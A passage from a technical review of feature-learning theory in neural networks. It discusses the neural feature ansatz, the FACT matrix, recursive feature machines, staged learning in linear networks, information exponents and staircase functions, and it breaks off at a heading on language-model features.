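Suppose that adjacent layers are balanced, meaning that $W_{l+1}^{\top}W_{l+1}=W_lW_l^{\top}$ for every $l$ below $L$. For three layers, two substitutions simplify the product:

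$$G=W_1^{\top}W_2^{\top}\,(W_3^{\top}W_3)\,W_2W_1=W_1^{\top}(W_2^{\top}W_2)^2W_1=(W_1^{\top}W_1)^3 .$$

Each further layer adds one more factor, so $G=(W_1^{\top}W_1)^L$, and therefore

$$W_1^{\top}W_1=G^{1/L}.$$

With two layers the exponent is one half, which is why two-layer studies compare the NFM with the square root of the AGOP. If the AGOP gives one direction 64 times the weight of another, the NFM gives it 8 times the weight in a two-layer network, 4 times in a three-layer network and only twice in a six-layer one. The original one-example proof could not determine the exponent, because a matrix with a single direction is proportional to every power of itself.

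Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the relation holds exactly throughout training if the layers start balanced and training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Gradient flow changes $W_{l+1}^{\top}W_{l+1}$ and $W_lW_l^{\top}$ at the same rate, so balanced layers stay balanced. The relation follows from the layers sharing the total amplification equally. It holds even before the network has learned anything, so in this setting it cannot be what produces the features.

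Ordinary random weights are not balanced, so for them the proof needs weight decay, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ that continually shrinks the weights. The imbalance then fades as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, and the gap between the NFM and $G^{1/L}$ is at most of order $e^{-2\lambda t/L}$, so the guarantee weakens with depth. Tansley and colleagues trained networks with several linear layers followed by one ReLU layer, using ordinary gradient methods on 2,048 examples. Deeper networks did align more slowly. The first-layer NFM matched the AGOP of the linear part best when the exponent was $1/L$, both for balanced initial weights and, with enough weight decay, for unbalanced ones.

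Cosine similarity measures the match between the two matrices, and is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they have no overlap. In a network with five linear layers, it rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 afterwards. Since untrained weights can already score above 0.9, high scores should be interpreted cautiously.

### Networks that fit the data and break the ansatz

With nonlinear functions, a network can fit its target perfectly and still violate the ansatz at every exponent. Tansley and colleagues take the target $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, with inputs spread equally over the four quadrants of the plane. A network with two hidden ReLU units and no offsets can match this target in only one way, apart from rescaling or reordering the units: one unit must respond to each coordinate. Each coordinate is positive half the time, and both are positive a quarter of the time,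 so

$$W^{\top}W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every positive power of $G$ has non-zero off-diagonal entries, so none is proportional to the NFM. But the cosine similarity between the two matrices is $4/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.89, which most experimenters would count as good agreement.

The example becomes more troubling if we add a third hidden unit with input weights $(1,1)$ and an output weight of zero. The function stays the same, but the NFM becomes $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ and the ansatz holds exactly. So whether a network satisfies the ansatz can depend on a unit that contributes nothing to the output.

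The AGOP can also be a poor guide to which directions are useful. One example is the target $\tfrac{1}{10}\cos(100x_1)+x_2$, from a family that the same paper analyses, with $x_1$ uniformly distributed between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The cosine term is small but steep, so the AGOP gives $x_1$ fifty times the weight of $x_2$. Yet the predictor $x_2$, which ignores $x_1$, is never wrong by more than 0.1.

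The neural feature ansatz partly failed in experiments from *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026). In ReLU networks trained on targets that depended on 6 to 12 directions, the leading AGOP eigenvectors lined up well with the correct subspace. That subspace contained 83% to 90% of the AGOP's total weight but only 29% to 50% of the squared first-layer weights. Under simple proportionality, the two shares would be equal. The paper does not test other exponents, and a square root would narrow the gap because it flattens the differences between large and small eigenvalues. The paper studies polar updates, an alternative to plain gradient steps, so the training method may also account for part of the gap.

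### Equations derived from the end of training

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, start from what must be true when training stops. Belkin, one of the originators of the ansatz, is a co-author. Let $h_i$ be the input to a layer on example $i$, $\ell_i$ the loss on that example and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. At convergence the gradient of the total loss with respect to $W$ is zero:

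$$\lambda W+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial (Wh_i)}\,h_i^{\top}=0 .$$

Multiplying on the left by $W^{\top}$ and applying the chain rule gives

$$W^{\top}W=-\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\nabla_h\ell_i)\,h_i^{\top}.$$

The right-hand side is the FACT matrix, named after the theorem. It combines each input to the layer with the change in that input that would most reduce the loss. The equation has no adjustable exponent or unknown constant of proportionality. It applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, but it requires weight decay. It also holds at every point where the gradient vanishes, including bad solutions, so a network can satisfy it without having learned anything useful.

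Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, propose a broader set of relations. A layer turns its input $h_a$ into $h_b=Wh_a$, and $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the negative gradients of the loss with respect to each. Averaging over the training data, the hypothesis is that

$$\mathbb E[h_ah_a^{\top}]\propto\mathbb E[g_ag_a^{\top}]\propto W^{\top}W,\qquad \mathbb E[h_bh_b^{\top}]\propto\mathbb E[g_bg_b^{\top}]\propto WW^{\top}.$$

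Each chain contains three pairwise relations, for six in all. According to the paper, noise in the gradients expands the representation, weight decay contracts it, and the matrices align when the two effects balance. The proof assumes that the sizes of $h_a$ and $g_b$ hardly vary between examples, and that both the weights and the averaged matrices have stopped changing. Training on small random batches never quite reaches that state. The paper predicts that the relations will break most often in early layers, and its experiments support this.

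The relation between $g_a$ and $W^{\top}W$ is close to the ansatz, but it uses gradients of the loss instead of the output. This avoids a consistency problem in the ansatz. Suppose a network predicts a person's weight in kilograms and height in metres. If the height is switched to centimetres and the loss is adjusted to compensate, the same hidden weights are still optimal and the loss gradients do not change. But the height's contribution to the AGOP grows by a factor of 10,000, so the ansatz cannot hold in both sets of units unless both outputs depend on the same directions. The problem does not arise with a single output, because a change of units only rescales the whole AGOP.

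Boix-Adsera and colleagues compared all three candidates on the same networks. They trained ReLU MLPs with five hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and correlated each matrix with the NFM. At convergence, the FACT matrix generally fitted best, ahead of both the AGOP and the version based on loss gradients. However, this advantage appeared late in training. In the CIFAR-10 networks, FACT's correlation with the NFM was low for most of training and then rose sharply to nearly perfect. An equation that describes the network at convergence therefore explains little about how features form during training.

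The gap is widest on a dataset that the same researchers built to separate the two matrices. The target is $0.02\,x_1x_2+x_3x_4$, and all but about one input in 100,000 are the point $(1,1,0,0)$. The gradient at that point is $(0.02,0.02,0,0)$, so the AGOP's entries for $x_3$ and $x_4$ are close to zero. The network still needs large weights on $x_3$ and $x_4$ to fit the rare inputs, and weight decay keeps the weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ small. After a million training steps, the FACT matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the NFM, while the AGOP's was below 0.068. The paper proves that no exponent makes the ansatz hold on data of this kind. Nobody would meet such a dataset in practice, but it shows that a network can learn sensible first-layer features while its NFM and AGOP are almost entirely different.

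The ansatz may hold so often because the AGOP approximates a condition that converged solutions have to meet. For a kernel machine whose similarity function is $k(x^{\top}Mx')$, Boix-Adsera and colleagues show that the AGOP and the FACT matrix (multiplied by $M$) are sums of the same terms over pairs of training examples, with the pairs weighted differently. Both weights grow as the two examples become more similar, and on a modular addition task a linear fit between them had an $R^2$ of 0.987. The algebra covers kernel machines, so for networks this explanation remains a plausible suggestion.

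### Imposing the AGOP on a kernel machine

Supporters of the ansatz cite an intervention as evidence that it describes more than a correlation. In an RFM, they put the AGOP into the similarity function of a kernel method, and the method starts to learn features. The control is the same method with a fixed kernel, which cannot learn features.

*Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) extends it to neural collapse, a pattern known from trained classifiers. The activations for all training examples of one class shrink towards one point, and the points for different classes spread out at equal angles. The researchers used a Deep RFM, which builds a network one layer at a time. At each layer it fits a kernel machine, multiplies the data by the square root of that machine's AGOP and then applies a random, untrained nonlinear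 layer. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the data had almost completely collapsed after 18 layers. Multiplication by the AGOP accounted for all of the shrinkage within classes, and the random layers partly undid it.

A linear predictor shows why this happens. Suppose $f(x)=\beta^{\top}x$ fits the training labels exactly, where each label $y$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The AGOP is $\beta\beta^{\top}$. After multiplication by its square root, the inner product of two training inputs is

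$$x^{\top}\beta\beta^{\top}x'=y\cdot y',$$

which is 1 for two inputs of the same class and 0 otherwise. All the inputs of a class have landed on one point, at right angles to the other classes. The paper proves a gradual version for kernels that are nearly linear and data with at least as many dimensions as examples, in which every layer brings the data closer to collapse by a constant factor, up to a small error.

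In RFMs, the AGOP causes the features, because the algorithm has no other way of getting them. Their success is weaker evidence that the AGOP in particular is needed. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced it with the FACT matrix, average accuracy on 120 tabular datasets was 85.22%, compared with 85.10% for the AGOP and 83.71% for a fixed kernel. Both versions also found the relevant coordinates when the target was a product of two, three or four of fifty inputs. On modular addition, both reached 100% test accuracy with visibly different feature matrices. The FACT version was less stable, and on modular addition its matrix had to be averaged with the previous round's. Still, if two different updates give a kernel machine much the same abilities, we can't tell from its success which of them, if either, a neural network resembles.

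The neural collapse paper's evidence from trained networks depends on the ansatz. Beaglehole and colleagues split each weight matrix into three factors, $W=USV^{\top}$, where $V^{\top}$ and $U$ only rotate and $S$ stretches. The final rotation $U$ doesn't affect how tightly classes cluster, and the other two factors are determined by the NFM, which equals $VS^2V^{\top}$. In MLPs and two kinds of image network trained from small initial weights, multiplication by $SV^{\top}$ produced most of the within-class shrinkage, and the nonlinear step produced much less. This ties collapse firmly to the NFM. The evidence linking the NFM to the AGOP is their cosine similarity, which averaged 0.74 both for MLPs on MNIST and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. That is far above the 0.04 or so expected from unrelated directions, but the researchers did not change a network's AGOP and measure the effect on collapse.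 Ziyin and colleagues' rival account can also produce collapse. They prove that, for the last hidden layer of a classifier that fits its data perfectly, their six relations are equivalent to neural collapse, provided that the loss gradients are uncorrelated and equally large across the outputs.

### How gradient descent aligns the weights

A causal account has to explain how training brings the NFM and the AGOP together. *Feature learning as alignment* (Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala, 2024) starts from the chain-rule formula $G=W^{\top}CW$, where $G$ is the AGOP and $C$ describes how the later layers respond to the layer's output. If $C$ were the identity, the two matrices would be equal. In one of the paper's networks, the standard deviation of $C$'s eigenvalues was 5.9 times their mean, yet the NFM and the AGOP still had a correlation of 0.93. Replacing $C$ with a matrix that had the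 same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors lowered the correlation to 0.53. The match therefore depends partly on $W$ sending its output in the directions to which the later layers respond, although more than half of the correlation remained without this agreement.

Gradient descent gives a reason for this agreement. For squared error and a single output, one step changes the weights by

$$\Delta W=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)\,u_i\,h_i^{\top},\qquad C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_iu_i^{\top},$$

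where $u_i$ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to $Wh_i$. The update and $C$ consist of the same vectors $u_i$, so the layer grows in directions that already affect the output. To isolate this effect, Beaglehole and colleagues subtracted the initial weights before computing both matrices. The resulting correlation was close to 1 early in training, while the ordinary correlation caught up only as the changes outgrew the random starting weights. Their measurements also suggest that, early on, the weights move towards $C$ more than $C$ moves towards the weights. For data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and under assumptions about the target and the nonlinear function, they prove that the two centred matrices start to grow in the same way.

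This is the best support for a causal reading in networks, because it identifies a process and a direction. But the AGOP only partly describes that process, because the update multiplies each $u_i$ by the remaining error on that example and the AGOP leaves the error out. Both rival equations include the error through the gradient of the loss.

Beaglehole and colleagues also intervened on networks using Speed Limited Optimization, which normalises the gradients layer by layer. They report that it greatly raises the correlation between the NFM and the AGOP and improves the learned features, as a causal account predicts. But the method changes how fast every layer learns, which could raise the correlation and improve the features independently. A cleaner test would hold the learning speeds fixed and push only the NFM towards or away from the AGOP.

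### Tests in transformers

The same paper reports a direct test in a small language model, a GPT-type transformer trained on Shakespeare. The researchers measured the correlation for the query, key and value weights, which control how attention moves information between positions. As in the MLPs, the correlation was higher after they subtracted the initial weights, especially early in training and in the deeper layers.

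Ziyin and colleagues studied a larger model, a six-layer transformer with 100 million parameters trained on web text. They compared the outputs of the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) with the gradients of the loss with respect to those outputs. The output and gradient matrices aligned more closely with each other than different heads in the same layer did. The eigenvalues of the two matrices were related by power laws in the first two layers, with exponents of about 3 and 2, and were roughly proportional in the later layers. This supports the alignment hypothesis in a language model but does not test the ansatz, because the relation does not involve the weights.

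Both experiments looked at attention rather than at MLP blocks, and neither group altered the proposed cause inside the transformer.

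## The view that features are learned in stages

The neural feature ansatz relates two matrices at a given moment in training. Even if it held exactly, it would leave open which features a network learns first, and how much time and how many examples each one takes. Another group of theorists starts from these questions and holds that the answers follow from the target function, the distribution of the inputs and the size of the initial weights. In their view, training alternates between long plateaus, when the loss barely changes, and short drops, when the network learns a feature.

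### A linear network, solved mode by mode

The clearest case is a two-layer linear network, $f(x)=W_2W_1x$, trained under squared error. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the training dynamics of this network, assuming that the inputs are uncorrelated and have the same variance in every direction. What the network can learn then depends only on the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode pairs an input direction with an output direction, and its strength $s$ measures how well the first predicts the second.

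Suppose that the initial weights keep the modes apart, so that each one uses its own direction in the hidden layer. A mode then needs only two numbers: $a$ for the weights leading into the hidden layer and $b$ for the weights leading out. With time measured in units of one over the learning rate, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab).$$

If $a$ and $b$ start equal, they stay equal, and the learned strength $u=ab$ obeys

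$$\frac{du}{dt}=(a^2+b^2)(s-u)=2u\,(s-u).$$

The factor $u$ produces the plateau. Each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weight, so when both are tiny, neither can grow quickly. The factor $s-u$ stops the growth once the mode is complete. From a starting value $u_0$, the mode reaches half its final size at

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\!\Big(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\Big).$$

With $u_0=0.001$, this is about 1.04 for a mode of strength 4 and about 3.45 for a mode of strength 1. If the target contains both modes, the loss is $\tfrac12(4-u)^2$ for the first plus $\tfrac12(1-u)^2$ for the second.

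| Time | Learned strength, $s=4$ | Learned strength, $s=1$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1.0 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3.5 | 4.00 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 5.0 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The loss hardly changes until time 0.5, falls by a factor of 17 by time 1.5, and then almost stops falling. At time 1.5, the strong mode has nearly reached its final size, but the weak mode has reached only 2% of its final size.

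A single-layer linear model can represent the same functions, but it doesn't learn in stages. It has one weight per mode, which obeys $dw/dt=s-w$, so every mode reaches half its final size at $t=\ln 2\approx0.69$, whatever its strength. The stages therefore come from multiplying two sets of small weights.

Smaller initial weights move the stages further apart. With $u_0=10^{-6}$, the two half-way times become 1.90 and 6.91, so the gap roughly doubles, but each rise, once it starts, takes as long as before. With $u_0=0.5$, the weak mode begins half learned, the strong one is half learned by time 0.24, and there are no plateaus. Initial scale also separates rich from lazy training, and in this model its effect has an explicit formula.

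Each plateau lies near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions. Saxe and colleagues note that every local minimum of a linear network's loss is global, so a network that has learned only some of the modes can slow down but not get trapped. If the hidden layer has fewer units than there are modes, the network learns only the strongest modes.

Ordinary random weights do not keep the modes apart. To check whether this matters, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on 32 input patterns whose targets came from a branching tree, so some patterns were more closely related than others. The formula was a reasonable approximation for a linear network that started from small random weights and for a network with a tanh nonlinearity, though they warn that the second result probably depends on the task. Noise from sampling the data doesn't change the order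 in which modes are learned, at least in linear networks. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), a network with five modes still learned them from strongest to weakest under stochastic gradient descent, but each took longer. According to Simon and colleagues, greater depth, stronger mini-batch noise and penalties on large weights all increase a network's bias towards the strongest components.

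Because $a=b$ means that the layers are balanced, this solution satisfies the two-layer form of the ansatz at every moment, during both plateaus and drops. The ansatz therefore provides no information about when the drops occur.

A stepped loss curve is weak evidence that a particular network is learning features in stages. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (Berthier, Montanari and Zhou, 2023) lists several competing explanations for plateaus and sudden drops in the loss. One comes from kernel regression, which in high dimensions also learns functions of increasing complexity in separate steps, even though its similarity function never changes.

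### Finding one direction among many

A linear network cannot learn a nonlinear target, so theorists next ask how a network finds the inputs that such a target depends on. In a single-index model, the target is $y=g(\theta\cdot x)$, where $x$ has $d$ independent standard normal coordinates, $\theta$ is an unknown direction of unit length and $g$ is a function of one variable. In a multi-index model, the target depends on a few such directions. Finding the directions is harder than fitting the function, which has only a few variables once the directions are known.

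Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, worked out that cost for online training, in which the learner uses each example once. Let $w$ be the learner's current direction and $m=w\cdot\theta$ its correlation with the right one. They study problems in which the average loss depends only on $m$. The information exponent $k$ is the lowest power of $m$ in that loss:

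$$L(m)=L(0)-c\,m^k+\cdots,\qquad c>0.$$

A random direction in $d$ dimensions has a correlation $m$ of about $1/\sqrt d$ with $\theta$, which is 0.1 when $d=100$. The slope of the loss is proportional to $m^{k-1}$ at that point, so a larger $k$ makes the slope smaller at the start of training.

When the learner is a single neuron that already has the right $g$, the exponent $k$ can be found by writing $g$ as a sum of the Hermite polynomials $z$, $z^2-1$, $z^3-3z$ and so on, which are uncorrelated with one another when $z$ is standard normal. The exponent is the lowest degree that appears in the sum, ignoring the constant. The function $z^2$ has exponent 2, and $z^3-3z$ has exponent 3. But $z^3$ has exponent 1, because it equals $(z^3-3z)+3z$.

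A rough calculation shows how the exponent determines the number of examples $n$.

1. The learner starts at $m\approx1/\sqrt d$.
2. With step size $\delta/d$, each example raises $m$ by about $\delta m^{k-1}/d$ on average and also moves it at random by about $\delta/d$.
3. Over $n$ examples the random moves add up to about $\delta\sqrt n/d$. Unless this stays below $1/\sqrt d$, they swamp the initial correlation, so $\delta$ can be at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$.
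4. To escape, the learner must accumulate a push as large as $m$ itself, so $n\delta m^{k-1}/d\approx m$. For $k\ge3$, putting in the starting $m$ and the largest allowed $\delta$ gives $n\approx d^{\,k-1}$.

For $k=2$, $m$ grows exponentially and must double about $\log d$ times, so the count is of order $d\log d$. For $k=1$, the push is constant and the count is of order $d$. Ben Arous and colleagues prove these counts up to logarithmic factors, with matching lower bounds, for starting points on the correct side of $m=0$.

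The number of samples a fixed kernel needs depends instead on the degree of the polynomial. It is of order $d^p$ for degree $p$, as with the targets that motivated the RFM. The table compares the two counts at $d=100$. It ignores constants, and it includes logarithms only for $z^2$.

| Target, with $z=\theta\cdot x$ | Information exponent | Online gradient descent | Fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
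| $z$ | 1 | $d$ = 100 | $d$ = 100 |
| $z^2$ | 2 | $d\log d$ ≈ 460 | $d^2$ = 10,000 |
| $z^3-3z$ | 3 | $d^2$ = 10,000 | $d^3$ = 1,000,000 |
| $z^3$ | 1 | $d$ = 100 | $d^3$ = 1,000,000 |

The functions in the last two rows have the same degree and are equally hard for the kernel. For the neuron, they differ in difficulty by a factor of 100, because the linear part of $z^3$ leads it to the right direction and fitting the cubic part then requires almost no extra work. An ordinary MLP would do somewhat worse than the neuron in the table, since it would also have to learn $g$.

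The plateau appears here too. Once $m$ is well away from zero, the neuron needs only about $d$ more examples to finish. For $z^3-3z$ in 100 dimensions, that is roughly 1% of the total, so the loss would barely fall for the first 99% of the run.

### Using examples more than once

Ordinary MLP training passes over the same data many times, which can lower the count sharply. Suppose a gradient step on the example $(x_i,y_i)$ updates a neuron $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ while its output is still close to zero. The step adds a multiple of $y_ix_i$ to the neuron's weights. When the same example is used again, the neuron's input has shifted by an amount proportional to $y_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2$, and the new gradient contains $y_i$ multiplied by a nonlinear function of that shift. The second gradient therefore contains $y_i^2$, $y_i^3$ and higher powers of the label.

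These powers can contain a signal that the label itself lacks. If $y=z^3-3z$, the average of $yz$ is zero, which is why the exponent is 3. The average of $y^3z$ is

$$945-9\cdot105+27\cdot15-27\cdot3=324,$$

where 945, 105, 15 and 3 are the tenth, eighth, sixth and fourth moments of a standard normal variable. The cubed label therefore has a linear component along $\theta$. Earlier results that Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, summarise bring the count down to order $d$, up to logarithms, for a standard two-layer network and a broad class of targets. The class consists of targets whose information exponent is at most 2 after the best possible transformation of the labels. For $z^3-3z$ in 100 dimensions, the count falls from around 10,000 to around 100 times a logarithmic factor.

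No transformation of the label $z^2$ produces a linear signal, because the label is the same for $z$ and $-z$, so every function of it has zero correlation with $z$. Montanari and Wang call such directions hard, and call a direction easy if gradient descent starts to learn it within a fixed number of steps. One target can contain both kinds. For example, if $y$ depends on $z_1$ and $z_2$ and swapping them doesn't change it, then $z_1+z_2$ is typically easy and $z_1-z_2$ is hard.

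### A sharp threshold for the hard directions

For the hard directions, Montanari and Wang replace "of order $d$" with a number. They let $n$ and $d$ grow together with a fixed ratio $n/d$ and train only the first layer of a two-layer network. They prove that the weights are still almost at right angles to the hard directions after any fixed number of gradient steps. If $n/d$ is above a threshold, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss then acquires a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector points partly along a hard direction. The network can lower the loss by moving along this eigenvector, which is not available below the threshold.

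They tested the prediction on the target $z^2$, using a single neuron with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The predicted threshold was $n/d\approx6.0$, or about 6,000 examples for 1,000 inputs, and it matched the success rates over 60 runs at each of four dimensions from 1,000 to 4,000. The best known algorithm needs only $n/d=0.5$, or about 500 examples for 1,000 inputs. Starting the neuron from a good initial estimate instead of at random closed much of the gap, so the neuron needed more examples largely because the solution was hard to find from a random start.

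The same threshold explains a form of grokking. In a run with $n/d=17.5$, the neuron first fitted its training data and only later aligned with the target, when the gap between training and test error closed. The delay grows as $n/d$ approaches the threshold from above, because the downhill direction becomes shallower.

The curvature provably has a threshold. Simulations support the hypothesis that gradient descent then follows the downhill direction and learns the feature in a number of steps that grows like $\log d$, but nobody has proved this.

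### Why simple terms make harder ones learnable

In the examples so far, a network searches for each direction separately. Staircase functions, which Emmanuel Abbe and co-authors introduced in 2021, show how one feature can help with the next. Compare

$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1x_2x_3,$$

where $x_1,x_2,x_3$ are three of $d$ independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. Both targets depend on the same three inputs and contain the same cubic term.

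Suppose a hidden unit $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ has a smooth nonlinear function and small initial weights, each about $1/\sqrt d$. If the target is only the product $x_1x_2x_3$, the average push on $w_3$ is roughly $\sigma'''(0)\,w_1w_2$. In 100 dimensions, $w_1w_2$ is about $0.1\times0.1=0.01$. The pushes on $w_1$ and $w_2$ are equally small because each depends on the other two weights, so none of the three can start growing before the others.

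With the staircase, $w_1$ can grow first because the term $x_1$ pushes it with strength $\sigma'(0)$, which does not depend on the size of the weights. After $w_1$ has grown, the term $x_1x_2$ pushes $w_2$ with strength of about $\sigma''(0)\,w_1$, which is no longer small. After $w_2$ has grown as well, the cubic term's push on $w_3$ is no longer small either. The counting argument for the information exponent then suggests that the staircase needs on the order of $d$ fresh examples and the product $d^2$, or 100 and 10,000 here. A fixed kernel needs about $d^3$ for the cubic term in both targets because it cannot use what it has learned about $x_1$ to change its similarity function.

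Removing a step from the staircase makes the target harder to learn. With the target $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$, the network learns $x_1$ quickly, but the gradient for $w_2$ is then proportional to $w_3$, and the gradient for $w_3$ is proportional to $w_2$. Both weights start at about 0.1, so the network faces a problem like the one with exponent 2.

### An equation that should not work as well as it does

These arguments estimate how long stages last but don't give the whole loss curve. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026) replace the MLP with a simpler model in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*. The model multiplies the input by a trainable matrix $A$, forms every product of the resulting numbers and combines the products with trainable output weights. It would be a kernel machine if $A$ were fixed, but training $A$ makes it resemble an RFM, except that $A$ is learned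 by gradient descent rather than set using the AGOP.

For sufficiently simple targets, the training of this model reduces to a few ordinary differential equations (ODEs). With the two-term staircase $z_1+z_1z_2$, where $z_i$ is an input divided by its standard deviation, the loss is

$$\tfrac12\,(1-c_1a_1b_1)^2+\tfrac12\,(1-c_2a_1a_2b_2)^2 .$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ measure how much the first layer amplifies each input, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are output weights, and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the input variances and the nonlinear function. The theory consists entirely of gradient flow on this expression. The first bracket alone describes the two-layer linear network again, where a product of two numbers grows towards a target. Because $a_1$ also appears in the second bracket, learning the first term speeds up learning the second.

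Turnbull and colleagues compared the equations with MLPs of 8,192 hidden units. The predicted training times were very close for linear targets and slightly off for some quadratic ones. The equations also predicted that a network should learn a squared term such as $z_1^2-1$ in $\sqrt2$ times fewer steps than a product $z_1z_2$ of inputs with the same variance, and the MLPs did. On staircases with two and three terms, the loss fell in two and three stages, respectively, at roughly the predicted times.

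The equations have no rigorous derivation, and the paper presents their success as a surprise. The staircase steps also appeared only when the inputs had very different variances, by a factor of about 1,000 in the two-term experiment. Some of the separation between stages therefore comes from the data and not from the form of the target. Each experiment also used a single random start.

The simplification also removes individual hidden units, which some tasks depend on. When the target was a sum of two squared terms, about 500 of 8,000 units grew far larger than the rest, and the MLP's loss fell earlier than predicted. Networks that learn modular arithmetic rely on such specialised units, so the equations are unlikely to explain those networks.

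### Scaling arguments that reach attention

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, estimate how the required number of examples grows, without calculating exact curves. Their estimate applies to networks after very long, noisy training with weight decay, when the final weights behave like a random sample that favours small weights and a good fit. Networks that compute the target are extremely rare among random networks, and the data must outweigh that rarity. The number of examples needed is therefore roughly proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability that a random network matches the target. To estimate this probability, they consider several possible arrangements of the hidden units and choose the most probable one.

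Take a network with two hidden layers and the cubic target $z^3-3z$. If every unit remains random, the cost is of order $d^3$, as for a kernel. Suppose instead that $M$ of the $N$ units in the second hidden layer specialise, each responding to the relevant direction. Each specialised unit costs about $d$, and the output layer costs about $N/M$, since only that fraction of its input is useful. The total is

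$$Md+\frac NM,$$

which is smallest at $M=\sqrt{N/d}$, where it is of order $\sqrt{Nd}$. With $d=100$ and $N=10{,}000$, only about 10 units specialise, and the required number of examples falls from the order of 1,000,000 to the order of 1,000.

The first hidden layer could specialise instead, with a penalty of order $(N_1Nd)^{1/3}$, where $N_1$ is that layer's width. With the same numbers, this penalty is the smaller of the two when $N_1$ is below about 1,000. Widening the first layer should therefore move the specialised units to the second layer, and Rubin and colleagues observed such a move in trained networks.

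The same method works for a transformer's softmax attention. The inputs were $L$ random vectors of dimension $d$, and the target was a cubic function that combined pairs of positions. For $H$ attention heads, the estimated number of examples needed is of order $Ld^3$ if the heads stay random and $\sqrt{HLd^3}$ if they specialise. Quadrupling the context length $L$ should therefore double the number of examples that specialised heads need and quadruple the number that random heads need. In experiments, the performance curves for different context lengths lined up when plotted against the number of examples divided by $\sqrt{Ld^3}$, as the estimate for specialised heads implies.

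This quantitative prediction about a transformer component held, but the component had no MLP block and no layers above or below it. The method also describes networks only at the end of training, so it estimates how hard a feature is to learn but not the order in which features are learned. Rubin and colleagues present their rules as heuristics and leave general proofs to later work.

### Gaussian inputs and natural text

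Nearly all of these results assume normally distributed inputs and a target that depends on a handful of directions. In text, however, tokens are discrete and depend on one another over long distances, and word frequencies follow a power law. The next word also seems unlikely to depend on so few directions.

The mismatch affects the calculations because inputs spread equally in all directions contain no information about which direction matters, so the learner has to start from a correlation of $1/\sqrt d$ and get everything else from the labels. Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others. If the directions in which they vary most are useful for the task, the search could be much shorter than the $d^{k-1}$ estimate, and if the useful directions have little variance, it could be longer. Turnbull and colleagues take a first step towards such data by using unequal variances, which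 already change the timing a great deal.

Theorists mostly concede the point about data. Rubin and colleagues defend Gaussian inputs as an "unbiased baseline" for comparing functions and do not claim that they approximate real data. Simon and colleagues write that each solvable nonlinear model captures only part of the dynamics and that nobody has unified these models. The first two problems on their list are finding solvable models of deep, nonlinear learning and developing a theory that can handle natural data. They defend this work by arguing that a theory of the parts can be useful long before a theory of the whole exists, and that images, sound and text share statistical regularities that a theory could eventually use.

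That is a reasonable case for continuing the research, but a weak one for applying an information exponent to a language model. The successes that Simon and colleagues cite, such as better optimisers and rules for adjusting training settings with model size, do not come from index models or staircases.

The idea that simple features make harder ones learnable depends less on Gaussian inputs than the sample counts do. It requires only a target whose harder parts give almost no gradient until the network has learned the easier ones. One could test the idea in language models by removing from the training text a simple pattern that a more complicated one builds on, then checking whether the model learns the complicated one much later. Comparing $x_1x_2x_3$ with its staircase is a small version of this experiment, and the network does learn $x_1x_2x_3$ much later without the staircase's simpler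 terms.

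## The view that language models must be examined directly

Experimenters must know which patterns a language model represents before they can remove a simple one from the training text and see what the model then fails to learn. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore begin with the trained model. A theorist who chooses the target $x_1x_2x_3$ knows in advance which inputs matter, but nobody can write down the function that predicts the next word on a web page. Attention adds another difficulty because it lets a model complete a phrase by copying it from an earlier paragraph, which an MLP working on a single position cannot do.

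Language models also seem to hold far more features than any toy task requires. The targets in the theory of staged learning depend on a handful of directions. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) decomposed one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, into as many as 98,304 features, or 128 for each of the layer's 768 dimensions. They chose that number, so it is not a count of what the model represents, but larger sets of features did reconstruct the layer's activations better.

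### More features than dimensions

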